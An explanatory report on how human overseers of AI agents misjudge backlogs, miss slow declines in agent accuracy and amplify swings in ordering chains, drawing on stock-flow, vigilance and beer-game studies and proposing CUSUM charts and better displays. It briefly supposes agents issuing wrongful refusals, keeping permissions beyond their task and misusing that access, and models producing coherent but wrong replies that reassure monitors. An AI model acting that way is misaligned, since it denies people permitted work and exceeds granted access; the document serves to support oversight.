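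The students in Brehmer and Elg's study did not learn to allow for delay even after 60 fires with feedback and demonstrations, which is a reason for caution. But they had to learn the delay and apply it to the next fire themselves. A record and a predictive display, which shows where the system is heading, each do part of that work for the overseer.

Researchers could test whether a record of the damage that followed from each decision helps players by repeating the naval game and giving the record to half of them. If those players corrected their defence after a loss while the others went on delaying their attacks, the record would probably be worth keeping. Adding a third group that saw the effect of each decision immediately would show how much of the misplaced blame comes from delay.

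## Misjudging what accumulates

An overseer can also misread figures that are accurate and up to date. Suppose the complaints firm's agents pass difficult cases to human reviewers. The count of open complaints on the morning screen leaves these cases out, but a separate chart shows how many the agents sent each day and how many the reviewers cleared. Over 11 days, the number sent falls by three a day, from 60 to 30, while the reviewers clear 25 every day.

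| Day | Cases sent | Cases cleared | Added to the backlog that day | Total added so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| 4 | 51 | 25 | 26 | 122 |
| 7 | 42 | 25 | 17 | 182 |
| 10 | 33 | 25 | 8 | 215 |
| 11 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 220 |

The backlog grew even though the inflow halved, because the inflow stayed above the 25 cases a day that the reviewers can clear. The agents sent 495 cases and the reviewers cleared 275, which added 220 to the backlog. Clearing those extra cases would take the reviewers almost nine days even if no new ones arrived. If an overseer takes the falling inflow as a sign that the reviewers are catching up and moves one of them to other work, the backlog will grow faster.

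Researchers call it stock-flow failure when people wrongly infer how a stock changes from its inflow and outflow. People can make this mistake even when the system has no delays, side effects or feedback loops.

### The accumulation equation and the department store task

One line of arithmetic describes every stock:

S(t) = S(t−1) + I(t) − O(t)

S(t) is the stock at the end of period t, I(t) is the inflow during that period and O(t) is the outflow. The stock rises whenever the inflow is larger than the outflow, even if the inflow is falling. If the number of cases sent to the reviewers keeps dropping by three a day, the backlog will peak on day 12, at 222 cases above its starting level.

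The usual test of whether people understand accumulation is Sterman's department store task. A graph shows how many people enter and leave a store each minute for half an hour. Participants have to say when the most people entered and when the most left. They also have to say when the most people were in the store and when the fewest were.

The questions can be answered without calculation. More people enter than leave until minute 13, and more leave than enter after that, so the store is fullest at minute 13 and must be emptiest at either the start or the end. The area between the two lines after minute 13 is twice the area before it, so the store loses more people than it gained and is emptiest at minute 30.

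Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave the task to 173 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). All had studied calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Nearly all read the flows correctly, with 96% identifying when the most people entered and 95% when the most people left. But only 44% correctly identified when the most people were inside, and only 31% when the fewest were. About 29% thought the most people were inside at minute 8, when the number entering exceeds the number leaving by the most. A similar share made the corresponding mistake about when the fewest were inside. Another 17% said the graph couldn't answer the first of these two questions, and 25% said the same of the second.

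### Simpler graphs, familiar stories and rewards

Cronin and colleagues changed the task to test whether the students had done poorly because the graph was too busy, the story was unfamiliar, or an ungraded exercise gave them no reason to make an effort. Any of these explanations would make the results less worrying. In the table, the first percentage in each pair is the share of students who correctly named the fullest moment, and the second is the share who correctly named the emptiest.

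| Change to the task | Students | Correct with the change | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes of data instead of 30 | 63 at MIT | 52%, 41% | 44%, 31% |
| Bar graph instead of line graph | 64 at MIT | 69%, 55% | 52%, 41% |
| Table instead of sentences | 78 at MIT | 54%, 45% | 47%, 42% |
| Water in a bathtub instead of people in a store | 13 at Carnegie Mellon | 23%, 31% | 22%, 17% |
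| Distance between two cars instead of people in a store | 16 at Carnegie Mellon | 38%, 31% | 22%, 17% |
| Early release for correct answers (first attempt) | 32 at George Mason | 16%, 13% | 19%, 22% |
| A counting exercise beforehand | 37 at George Mason | 27%, 38% | 8%, 16% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though those for the bar graph and the counting exercise came close. Some groups were so small that the experiments could have missed a moderate benefit. The results are stronger evidence that no single change solves the problem than that none of the changes helps.

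The students offered early release could leave the hour-long session as soon as all four answers were right. After each attempt, the experimenter told them which answers were wrong. Of the 27 students who had first missed the fullest moment, only four found it on the second try. By the end of the hour, 81% had found the fullest moment and 84% the emptiest. Some may have found them only by ruling out the other likely points on the graph. At the complaints desk, nobody tells the overseer whether they have read a chart correctly.

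In the counting exercise, a store starts empty, and every minute ten people enter and five leave. The students had to write down how many people were in the store after each of the first five minutes. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, but 18 of the 37 students got it wrong, and most of these wrote 5 every time. None of the 18 later found when the store was fullest in the main task, compared with about half of those who had counted correctly.

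An earlier set of experiments had similar results. Cronin and Gonzalez (2007), in *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic systems*, told some of their 81 students that the graph showed money entering and leaving a bank account, something most people watch closely. They also told some students that researchers would use the answers to compare universities. Neither change improved the answers. Other students saw two parallel lines with five points each, which were easy to add up, but only 37% answered the stock questions correctly.

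### The correlation heuristic

Cronin and colleagues think many people use a shortcut they call the correlation heuristic, which is to assume that a stock follows the same pattern as its inflow or its net inflow (inflow minus outflow). To test this, they showed each of 282 more MIT students one of eight patterns of people entering and leaving a store, drawn as a graph, and asked them to draw the number of people inside. Overall, 54% drew the right shape. The share was 83% when both flows were constant and 19% when the inflow rose in an S-shaped curve. Of the wrong drawings, 71% had exactly the shape of the inflow or the net inflow.

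The shortcut does work in one case, when the net inflow grows exponentially, because the stock then grows exponentially too. This could mislead a firm expanding its use of agents. As long as the net inflow of cases rises by a steady percentage each week, the backlog soon grows at nearly the same rate, and the overseer has no reason to doubt the shortcut. The shortcut fails when growth slows, which is when an overseer is most likely to relax.

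Cronin and Gonzalez suggest a slightly different explanation, that people do calculate, but subtract the outflow from the inflow and forget what was already there. The students who wrote 5 five times made this mistake. In the review example, an overseer who copies the shape of the inflow would think the backlog had halved, while one who forgets the earlier cases would think it had grown by only five. The department store task can't easily separate the two explanations, because both can lead people to choose the moment of greatest net inflow.

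Difficulty reading the graph does not cause these errors. In *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017) showed 957 people online 18 versions of the graph and asked which of the two areas between the lines was larger. They were right about 98% of the time. Each person then answered the usual questions about one version, and only 18% identified when the total was highest and 13% when it was lowest. People who were better at comparing the areas did no better on these questions. They could see which area was larger but apparently did not realise that this would help them answer the questions.

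In *Metacognition in action as a possible explanation for stock-flow failure*, Aşık and Doğança Küçük (2021) asked 40 mathematics education students in Turkey to think aloud while answering four questions about people entering and leaving a store. Six answered all four correctly at the first attempt, and eight more did so after being told they had made a mistake. One unsuccessful student reasoned that the store was fullest in minute 4 because the most people entered then. Only nine students mentioned that people were accumulating in the store, and five of these still failed because they got stuck on the minute-by-minute addition. Thirty-six of the 40 did not try to check their answers.

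The same students found the bathtub task easier. In this task, people draw the water level in a bathtub that drains at a constant rate while the inflow switches between a higher and a lower rate. Half the students got it right on the first attempt. Cronin and Gonzalez report that only 36% of the MIT students who took an earlier version did.

### What raises scores

Other researchers blame the task more than the people. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design* describes an experiment with 277 people aged 18 to 75 from varied backgrounds. About 80% solved stock and flow problems presented only in words. Small changes, such as stating the initial stock, also reduced errors substantially.

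This seems to contradict Cronin and colleagues, whose students did no better with sentences than with a table. But those sentences only listed how many people entered and left in each of 12 minutes, so the students still had to work out the pattern. Words may help only when they describe the pattern for the reader.

The department store task doesn't give the initial number of people in the store, which is a fair complaint, and one of the Turkish students got stuck on it. The task asks only when the store was fullest, so the number is unnecessary, but its absence could explain why some people said the answer couldn't be determined. It can't explain all the errors, because in the drawing experiment a dot marked the initial number of people and 46% of the students still drew the wrong shape.

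Practice with similar problems can help too. In *Understanding stocks and flows through analogy*, Gonzalez and Wong (2011) gave 63 people two practice problems, one about a bank account and one about a water tank, before the department store task. Step-by-step instructions explained when a stock rises and falls, and participants wrote down what the problems had in common. Among those whose practice problems had a stock that rose and fell as it does in the store, 66% identified when the store was fullest and 72% when it was emptiest, compared with 42% and 39% of those whose practice problems had a stock that behaved differently.

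However, the benefit was clear only in the group whose practice graphs were essentially the same as the test graph. In a second experiment, with 83 people, practising on a stock that behaved in the same way made no significant difference overall. It did help the 25 people who had drawn the practice stocks incorrectly. Among them, 67% of those with matching problems then found the fullest moment, compared with 23% of the others. People who most need help may therefore gain from comparing examples, but 25 people are too few to be sure.

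A brief prompt may be enough to improve some answers. Lakeh and Ghaffarzadegan tested 400 people and report in *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* that answering an analytical question just before the department store task significantly improved participants' chances of getting the stock questions right. *Seeing the forest for the trees predicts accumulation decisions*, by Fischer and Gonzalez, links success to looking at the whole pattern instead of single points. *How important is abstraction for understanding accumulation in environmental problem solving?* describes two later studies with 353 students that only partly supported that idea.

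Pictures and group discussion may also help. *Using pictograms improves the understanding of Stock-Flow Systems* cites an earlier experiment in which replacing line graphs with small pictures raised scores considerably. In *Rethinking intuition of accumulation principles*, a study of carbon emissions, groups looked at future scenarios and had to agree on a graph before each member took a test alone. Afterwards, 75.9% showed a sound understanding of accumulation. The treatment combined scenarios with discussion, so it is unclear which of them helped.

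Stock-flow failure is therefore easier to correct than the MIT results suggest. But in the experiments with practice problems and analytical questions, people got help only minutes before the test. An overseer who reads the same screen every morning for months may forget a lesson or stop noticing a prompt, whereas a better format stays on the screen.

### From reading stocks to managing them

People who do badly on these tests won't necessarily manage real stocks badly. Strohhecker's *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure* tested the connection with 79 students at a German business school. They first ran a simulated pump factory for 26 weeks. Each week they decided how many pumps to start making, and the pumps reached the warehouse three weeks later. Large stocks cost money, while shortages drove customers away. The students then took a test of five accumulation tasks, including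 versions of the department store and bathtub tasks, and scored 49% on average.

Students who scored higher on the test of accumulation ran the factory at lower cost, but the scores explained only about 10% of the differences in cost among the 72 usable games. After Strohhecker controlled for intelligence and knowledge of economics, the scores no longer had a significant effect on cost. That analysis covered only 63 students, and those who understood accumulation also tended to score higher on the other two measures, so the separate effects are hard to estimate.

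In later work, understanding accumulation plays a modest role in performance. Strohhecker and Leyer (2019), in *How stock-flow failure and general cognitive ability impact performance*, found that general cognitive ability improved control partly by improving stock-flow thinking, but mattered more overall than stock-flow thinking did. They advise firms to emphasize selecting able managers more, and training people to avoid stock-flow failure somewhat less. *Intelligence and (Mis)Understanding of Accumulation as Explaining Factors of Stock Management Failures* concludes that earlier research overstated the effect of understanding accumulation on management. Even with intelligence included, its model explained only about 17% of the differences in performance.

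The weak connection may be partly due to the pump factory's screen, which showed the finished stock, the unfinished pumps and the order backlog as numbers. Students did not have to infer these from the flows, so a test of that skill would be a poor predictor of how well they played. The skill could matter much more for an overseer who sees only flows.

Seeing the stocks did not make the students good managers, though. Thirty-three of the 72 had higher costs than if they had started producing exactly what customers ordered each week. Neglecting goods already ordered is a separate error, seen in simulated supply chains.

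### Stocks that build up around AI agents

Participants in these experiments were mostly students, along with volunteers recruited online. None of the experiments tested overseers of AI systems, so stock-flow failure in overseers is an inference. The inference is fairly safe when an overseer has to judge a backlog from a chart of cases arriving and leaving, because participants did almost exactly that in the department store task. It is weaker for an overseer who has watched the same backlog for a year and talks to the reviewers every day.

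Many other stocks can build up around AI agents:

- Unreviewed code. Suppose a firm's coding agents submit 40 changes a day and its engineers can review 20. If the firm slows the agents to 30 changes a day, the amount of unreviewed code still grows by ten changes a day.
- Stale records. Customers move house and products change, so some of the records that agents rely on go out of date every day. If the firm prevents half of the new errors, the old ones remain until someone corrects them.
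- Granted permissions. Agents may receive access to a file or payment system for one task and keep it afterwards. If a firm grants 12 permissions a week and revokes four, its agents will have 416 more after a year, although no single week looks alarming.

A firm can notice a growing review backlog because reviewers get tired and customers get impatient. Unneeded agent permissions can also accumulate, but they don't keep anyone waiting, so the firm may not notice them until an agent misuses its access.

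The most direct remedy is to show the stock itself. The complaints overseer's screen should show the number of cases waiting for review and a line graph of that number over recent weeks. The overseer then doesn't have to infer the backlog from two flows, which nearly half of the MIT students could not do reliably even in simple drawings.

The screen should also keep the flows. Spiller and colleagues (2019) argue in *Judgments Based on Stocks and Flows* that people can judge the same data differently depending on whether they see it as a stock or a flow. On day 11 of the review example, a chart of the backlog shows its highest level so far, while a chart of the net inflow shows that the backlog's daily growth has fallen from 35 cases to five. The overseer needs the backlog figure to tell customers how long they will wait, and the net inflow to decide whether the reviewers need help.

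A sentence above the charts could combine the two: "220 more cases are waiting than 11 days ago, and the number is still rising by five a day." This would apply the finding that people do better when a problem is presented in words, and the overseer would not have to do the addition.

A firm can only display the stocks it counts. If it logs permissions only when someone grants them, it can chart grants per week but not how many permissions are still active, which is what the overseer needs to know.

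## Noticing slow decline

People eventually notice a growing backlog, but AI agents can get worse at their work without anyone noticing. Silent degradation is a fall in a system's reliability that triggers no alert. Suppose the share of cases that the complaints firm's agents settle correctly falls from 90% to 84% over several months. Because the decline is gradual, the overseer has no specific date to investigate, as they would if the share had dropped suddenly after a software update.

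The overseer could miss the decline because each week's step is too small to attract attention, because their idea of what is normal has shifted as the agents got worse, or because the figures vary so much by chance that nobody could detect it yet. The remedy depends on the reason, since concentrating harder won't make noisy figures clearer, and more data won't help an overseer who has forgotten how good the agents used to be.

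### Small steps

People can miss large changes in plain view if the changes happen gradually. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, asked people to find the one thing changing in a photograph. Over 12 seconds, an object faded in or out, or something changed colour. People located 64% of the object changes and 31% of the colour changes. A separate group, who saw the same changes happen instantly, located 97% and 92%. Some successes were probably luck, since people who only guessed what might change were right 16% to 20% of the time.

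These people knew that something was changing and were looking for it. Anyone who looked at the right spot could see the change, but it did not draw their attention there. They found more of the colour changes (41%) when a brief blank screen separated the original photograph from the altered one than when the colour changed gradually. Simons and colleagues suggest that people who expect an interruption try to memorise the picture, while people watching a gradual change trust it to catch their eye. One person in a pilot study worked this out and began to study the picture at the start, close both eyes and look again at the end.

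Figures on a screen are easier to compare than photographs, because anyone can see that 84 differs from 90. But an overseer who checks the screen every morning mostly compares today's figures with yesterday's. The pilot participant's trick would work here too. The overseer could save a copy of the screen and compare it with the live screen three months later.

### Moving standards

Suppose wrongful refusals start at 2% of cases and rise by a tenth of a percentage point each week. After a year they reach 7.2%. An overseer who compares each week's rate with the average of the previous four weeks never sees a difference of more than a quarter of a point. Comparing each week's rate with the first week's would show the full rise of 5.2 points.

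*Informing the Boiling Frog*, a post by researchers who study how people perceive climate change, describes the same problem on a timescale of decades. If people reset their idea of normal every few years, they may never become alarmed, however much the climate changes.

A fixed number solves this for anything the firm can count, but the overseer may also judge quality by reading some of the agents' replies. If the overseer's standards fall as the replies get worse, the scores will stay level. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a way to check for this. Judges rated the same control idea in two separate waves, so any change in its rating had to come from the judges. The study then tested whether ratings of AI-generated ideas had changed by more than that. The complaints firm could mix a few replies from last year into the overseer's monthly sample. If the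 old replies now score higher than they did originally, the overseer has become more lenient.

### Too little evidence

Suppose a member of staff rechecks 50 randomly chosen settlements every week. If the agents are right 90% of the time, the sample will contain five errors on average, and between two and eight in about nine weeks out of ten. If the error rate rises to 16%, the average rises to eight, so a typical week after the decline is still within the range that was normal before it.

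Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gives a formula for the smallest fall in accuracy that a batch of right-or-wrong outcomes can reveal. For a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time and catches a real fall 80% of the time, it is approximately:

d = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / √n

Here p₀ is the old accuracy, p₁ is the new one, d is the difference between them and n is the number of outcomes. Starting from 80% accuracy, 20 outcomes are enough to detect a fall of about 24 points, 120 to detect 10 points and 360 to detect 5. Because of the square root, detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many outcomes.

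For the complaints agents, noticing a fall from 90% to 85% would take about 250 rechecked cases, or five weeks at 50 a week. This estimate is optimistic because the formula assumes a single test of independent outcomes, and an overseer who tests the figures every week needs a stricter standard to avoid extra false alarms.

### Long watches and rare errors

Inattention is the more familiar explanation for missed warnings. During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens for German submarines missed more and more signals as their flights went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory with the Clock Test, a simulated radar display. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

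Many later experiments found the same decline. Often people had become more reluctant to report a signal, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were, but were no worse at telling signals from background. People also catch a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, so as agents improve, their remaining errors may become easier to miss. Practice with frequent signals improves performance after signals become rare, which is one reason to train reviewers on batches containing many known errors.

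The vigilance findings apply best to someone who reads case after case without a break. An overseer who spends ten minutes a day on a summary is unlikely to tire in the same way. The main difficulty for that overseer is combining evidence scattered over weeks, which Tan and colleagues studied more directly.

### How large a loss people report

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. Each person worked through 12 scenarios. A training phase, usually of 60 trials, showed them how reliable the aid was, either 75% or 90%. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. The aid's errors were false alarms in some scenarios and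 missed scratches in others.

Participants checked the aid's individual outputs and watched for a decline in its overall reliability. They pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that a lasting decline had occurred. Tan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate how large a decline had to be to have a 50% chance of being reported within a given number of trials.

| Trials so far | Loss needed, starting from 75% | Loss needed, starting from 90% |
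|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

People needed a much smaller loss to report a failure when they had more time. The figures for 20 trials are the least certain, because they are extrapolated from an experiment in which nobody experienced a loss of more than 10 points. The two starting levels differ clearly only at 80 and 100 trials, where people needed a larger loss to report a failure in the more reliable aid.

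Tan and colleagues think that a very reliable aid creates a strong expectation, so people dismiss its first few extra errors as chance. This is plausible, but the lower thresholds at 75% don't mean that people detected losses better there. People were readier to report a failure in the less reliable aid, whether or not it had got worse. In Tan and colleagues' model, a typical participant has about a 31% chance of reporting a failure after 100 trials with an aid that stays at 75% reliability, compared with 9% for one that stays at 90%.

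The participants also differed greatly in how readily they reported a failure. Under the model, a typical participant has a 55% chance of reporting a 5-point loss from 90% within 100 trials. The chance is about 16% for someone one standard deviation more cautious and about 89% for someone one standard deviation less cautious. The less cautious person would also report a failure 39% of the time when nothing had changed. A firm with a single overseer may not know how cautious that person is.

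### People compared with a simple counter

A mediocre detection rate could mean that people used the evidence badly or that there was too little of it. One way to find out which is to compare people with a program that counts every error. For example, the program could raise an alarm if it counts 15 or more errors in 100 trials, when the system normally makes ten.

| Fall from 90% | Counter raises an alarm | Typical participant reports a failure |
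|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 9% |
| 5 points | 54% | 55% |
| 10 points | 92% | 94% |

The counter's figures come from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of errors when every trial has the same chance of error. The participant's figures come from Tan and colleagues' fitted model. The two sets of figures match very closely. They are also close for the less reliable aid, where a counter that raised an alarm at 28 errors would catch about 70% of 5-point losses with 28% false alarms, compared with 68% and 31% for the typical participant.

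This suggests that scarce evidence may limit detection as much as inattention does. If so, a more alert person looking at the same 100 cases would gain little, and the firm would do better to check more cases.

The comparison is rough, though, because participants could report a failure at any trial, while the counter decides only once, at the end. The counter is also given the exact normal error rate, 10%, which participants had to estimate from the training phase. A busy overseer would probably do worse than the participants, who knew that reliability might fall and that watching for it was part of their job.

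A more serious problem is that the experimenters may have scheduled the errors instead of leaving them to chance. If every scenario with 90% reliability contained exactly 10 errors and every scenario with 85% reliability contained exactly 15, the counter would always be right, and people would seem to perform poorly by comparison.

The table also describes a person of typical caution. Averaged over the model's whole range of caution, false reports rise to about 17%, while detection of a 5-point loss stays just above half. A counter with the same rate of false alarms would catch roughly 70% of these losses. So even if chance did determine the errors, the group detected fewer losses than it could have because its members applied such different standards. A written rule about when to investigate would remove that variation.

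People can also have too little evidence because they decide too soon. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 students watched a robot arm in virtual reality sort objects into two bins. Once a student felt familiar with the robot's accuracy, the accuracy either stayed the same or changed by 25 or 50 percentage points. The students then pressed a button when they felt confident about the robot's current accuracy, typically after only five to seven more objects.

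The students identified the direction of large changes 67% of the time and small ones 48% of the time. When nothing had changed, they said so only 36% of the time. Students who watched for longer tended to be right more often. When accuracy rose from 50% to 75%, the students were right half the time. Furuya and colleagues calculate that treating four or more successes in six as an improvement would have given the right answer 83% of the time. But six observations are too few even with this rule, because it would wrongly indicate an improvement 34% of the time if accuracy had stayed at 50%.

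### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the amount by which each result exceeds an acceptable level, so several slightly bad weeks count as much as one terrible week. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954.

The complaints firm could set one up in three steps using its 50 rechecked cases a week:

1. Find the normal number of errors from a period when the agents were working well. Here it is five.
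2. Choose the rise that the firm wants to catch, for example to eight errors a week, and take the halfway point, 6.5.
3. Choose an alarm level. A higher level gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to catch a real decline. Here it is 8.

Each week, the firm adds the number of errors to the running sum and subtracts 6.5. If the result is negative, the sum goes back to zero. As an equation:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − 6.5)

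S(t) is the sum after week t, and x(t) is the number of errors that week. In the example below, the agents get worse from week 4.

| Week | Errors in 50 cases | Errors minus 6.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 7 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 9 | +2.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 6 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 9 | +2.5 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 8 | +1.5 | 8.0 (alarm) |

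No week has more than nine errors, and nine can easily happen by chance. In week 7 the number falls to six, and an overseer looking only at the latest figure might think the problem had passed. But the sum barely drops, because one ordinary week does little to offset three bad ones.

This chart would take about six weeks on average to catch a rise to eight errors a week. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm whenever a week has 12 or more errors, would take about 11 weeks. Either rule would give a false alarm only once in several years.

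The chart depends on the normal level set in the first step. If the firm takes that level from a period when the agents were already getting worse, poor work will count as normal. If the firm updates the level every month, the chart's standard will shift over time, as the overseer's does.

It also needs somebody to find out which cases the agents got wrong. Şenol tested whether signals that can be measured without knowing the right answers could give a warning instead. Three language models held conversations of 100 turns in which they had to keep track of changing budgets, stocks and schedules. When the models worked from the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8% over the whole conversation, but its repeated replies to the same question became slightly more alike in wording and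 only a little less logically coherent. Agreement between the answers in those replies fell only from 79% to 64%, and it fell long after most of the accuracy had been lost. A supervisor watching these measures would have been reassured while the model was failing.

The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so stronger ones may not collapse like this. The result still shows that steady, coherent-sounding replies can be wrong, so the complaints firm should recheck cases rather than rely on polished writing.

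Şenol also tried CUSUM and other detectors on the conversations. None gave a reliable early warning in all three models, partly because accuracy began falling from the first turn, leaving no earlier period to compare with. In simulations, accuracy had to fall by about 50 points for the decline to be detected reliably from a single conversation. Combining 18 conversations reduced this to about 10 points. The complaints firm can combine results from all its agents in the same way, but this could hide a fault that affects only warranty claims. The firm could run a separate chart for each important type of complaint, though each chart would have fewer cases and take longer to raise an alarm.

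### Displays that make decline easier to see

Changing the display takes less work than checking more cases, and some formats help. *Monitoring dynamic processes with alphanumeric and graphic displays* reports three experiments in which people watched a simulated process that rose and fell in a regular wave, and had to notice when the pattern changed. They responded faster, detected more changes and raised fewer false alarms with line graphs than with tables. The advantage was largest when the wave's frequency changed and smaller when its overall level shifted. A slow decline is a shift in level, so a line graph should help the complaints overseer, but perhaps less than the general result suggests.

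Software can also point out changes. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) describes an experiment in which 22 people who were not trained operators monitored a simulated system that keeps a ship in position. They watched nine values, such as wind strength and thruster power, and had to choose the right response when an alarm sounded. In some scenarios, arrows marked values that had changed significantly.

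The arrows helped people who had spent the previous two minutes on another task, raising their correct responses from 58% to 78%. They did not help people who had watched throughout. That group was right 80% of the time without arrows and 70% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The complaints overseer is away from the screen for most of the day and so resembles the interrupted group.

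To catch slow decline, the flag should compare current figures with those from a fixed period when the firm knows the agents were working well. In the original design, an arrow appeared only if a value had changed by more than a set amount within five seconds. A decline spread over months would never trigger either that arrow or a flag comparing today's ratings with yesterday's.

Another option is to replace a continuous measure with a yes-or-no one. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, showed people a town's climate history either as winter temperatures or as a record of whether the local lake froze each winter. Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the freezing record thought climate change had affected the town more, even though the two sets of data showed equivalent trends. The difference was moderate (d =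 0.40 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54).

Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggest why. People who saw the freezing record were more likely to think there had been a sudden shift, and they agreed more closely on when it happened. Liu and colleagues call this shift an "illusion" because the underlying trend was gradual.

The complaints firm could likewise show a row of weekly marks for whether the agents met a 90% accuracy standard. A run of failures after months of successes would be hard to overlook. But the experiments showed that people took a real trend more seriously, not that they were better at telling a real trend from chance. A format that makes changes look more dramatic could also produce more false alarms. And because the decline would look sudden, the overseer could end up looking for something that went wrong in a particular week, when the agents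 had been getting worse for months.

Yes-or-no marks also discard information, because a week at 89% gets the same mark as a week at 60%. The firm could use the marks to attract the overseer's attention and keep the cumulative-sum chart for deciding when to investigate.

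## Chains of ordering agents with delays: the beer distribution game

Firms can also arrange AI agents in a chain, with each agent responding to requests from the one before it. The best-known simulation of such a chain is the beer distribution game, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed in the 1960s to teach management students. Researchers have recently let language models play every role, which makes it possible to compare people and AI agents on the same decisions.

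### One change in demand

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Each week, every player receives a shipment, fills as much of the incoming order as possible, and decides how many cases to order. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case on backorder costs $1. The team tries to keep its total cost low, but the players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

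In the usual version, an order takes two weeks to reach the supplier and the beer takes two more to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. The factory always waits three weeks for its own beer.

At the start, every player has 12 cases in stock and orders four a week. In week 5, customers begin buying eight cases a week and continue for the rest of the game. The beer the retailer orders in week 5 doesn't arrive until week 9, so until then the retailer receives four cases a week while customers order eight. By week 8, the 12 cases are gone and the retailer owes customers four. Ordering eight a week stops the decline but leaves the retailer permanently four cases short. To get back to 12 in stock, the retailer must also place a one-time order for 16 extra cases.

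The table compares two invented retailers whose wholesaler never runs out. Each orders eight cases a week plus half of what it thinks is missing. One counts only its stock, against a target of 12 cases. The other also counts the goods already on order, against a target of 36 cases, 12 in stock and 24 on order.

| Week | Stock, ignoring goods on order | New order | Stock, counting goods on order | New order |
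|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| 8 | −4 | 16 | −4 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 16 | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| 15 | 30 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 22 | −8 | 18 | 12 | 8 |

The retailer who ignores goods on order keeps reordering the same missing cases, and by week 11 has ordered 34 extra instead of 16. The swings grow for the same reason that the refund limit's swings grew when the figures were three weeks old.

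The wholesaler sees orders climb to 16 and fall to zero, although customers bought eight cases every week. A wholesaler who orders the same way will pass an even larger swing to the distributor. Researchers call this growing swing in orders along a supply chain the bullwhip effect. Some of it is reasonable when demand rises permanently, since even the careful retailer ordered 16 cases in week 5.

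### Sterman's ordering rule

To measure how much of the effect comes from error, Sterman described players' decisions with a rule:

order = max(0, expected demand + α × (S′ − S − β × SL))

- Expected demand is the player's forecast of incoming orders, based on past ones.
- S is the player's stock minus any cases owed.
- SL is the supply line, meaning everything the player has ordered but not yet received.
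- S′ is the player's target. It combines the stock the player wants with the part of the desired supply line that the player takes into account.
- α is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week.
- β is the share of the goods on order that the player takes into account. A player with a β of 1 counts them all, and a player with a β of 0 forgets them until they arrive.

The "max" only prevents negative orders. In the table above, both retailers have an α of 0.5, but one has a β of 0 and the other a β of 1.

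Sterman fitted the rule to the orders of 44 players, a mix of students and executives, in 11 teams. On average, it explained 71% of the variation in a player's orders. The average β was 0.34, which means that players counted, on average, only about a third of the goods they had on order. Five of the 44 counted more than two thirds.

Teams' costs averaged $2,028, about ten times the $204 that results from using the same rule with the best settings. Customers never bought more than eight cases a week, but peak orders averaged 15 at the retailer and 32 at the factory. Sterman had records of 48 games and dropped most of them because of bookkeeping mistakes, which were slightly more common in the costliest games, so the full set of teams probably did a little worse than the teams he kept.

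A single player can make the swings larger or smaller. In a team called Grizzly, the factory player ignored goods on order entirely. The distributor's orders rose from four cases to 20, and the factory's rose from four to 50. In a team called Suds, the distributor's orders reached 50, but the factory player counted everything on order and raised production by less than that.

After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a wave that peaked between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. They blamed customers for their troubles, and few suspected that their own team had produced the wave.

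### Showing players the whole chain's stock

In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) removed the surprise in demand by writing its distribution on the board for everyone to see. Customers bought between zero and eight cases each week, with every number equally likely. In theory, players in this version should pass on the orders they receive, and the swings should not grow.

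Eleven teams of students played for 48 simulated weeks, and the variance of orders rose in 82% of the steps from one player to the next. A case in stock reduced a player's next order about eight times as much as a case on order did, although the two should count equally. All 44 players gave too little weight to goods on order. Five teams of logistics managers, many of whom already knew the game, made the same mistake.

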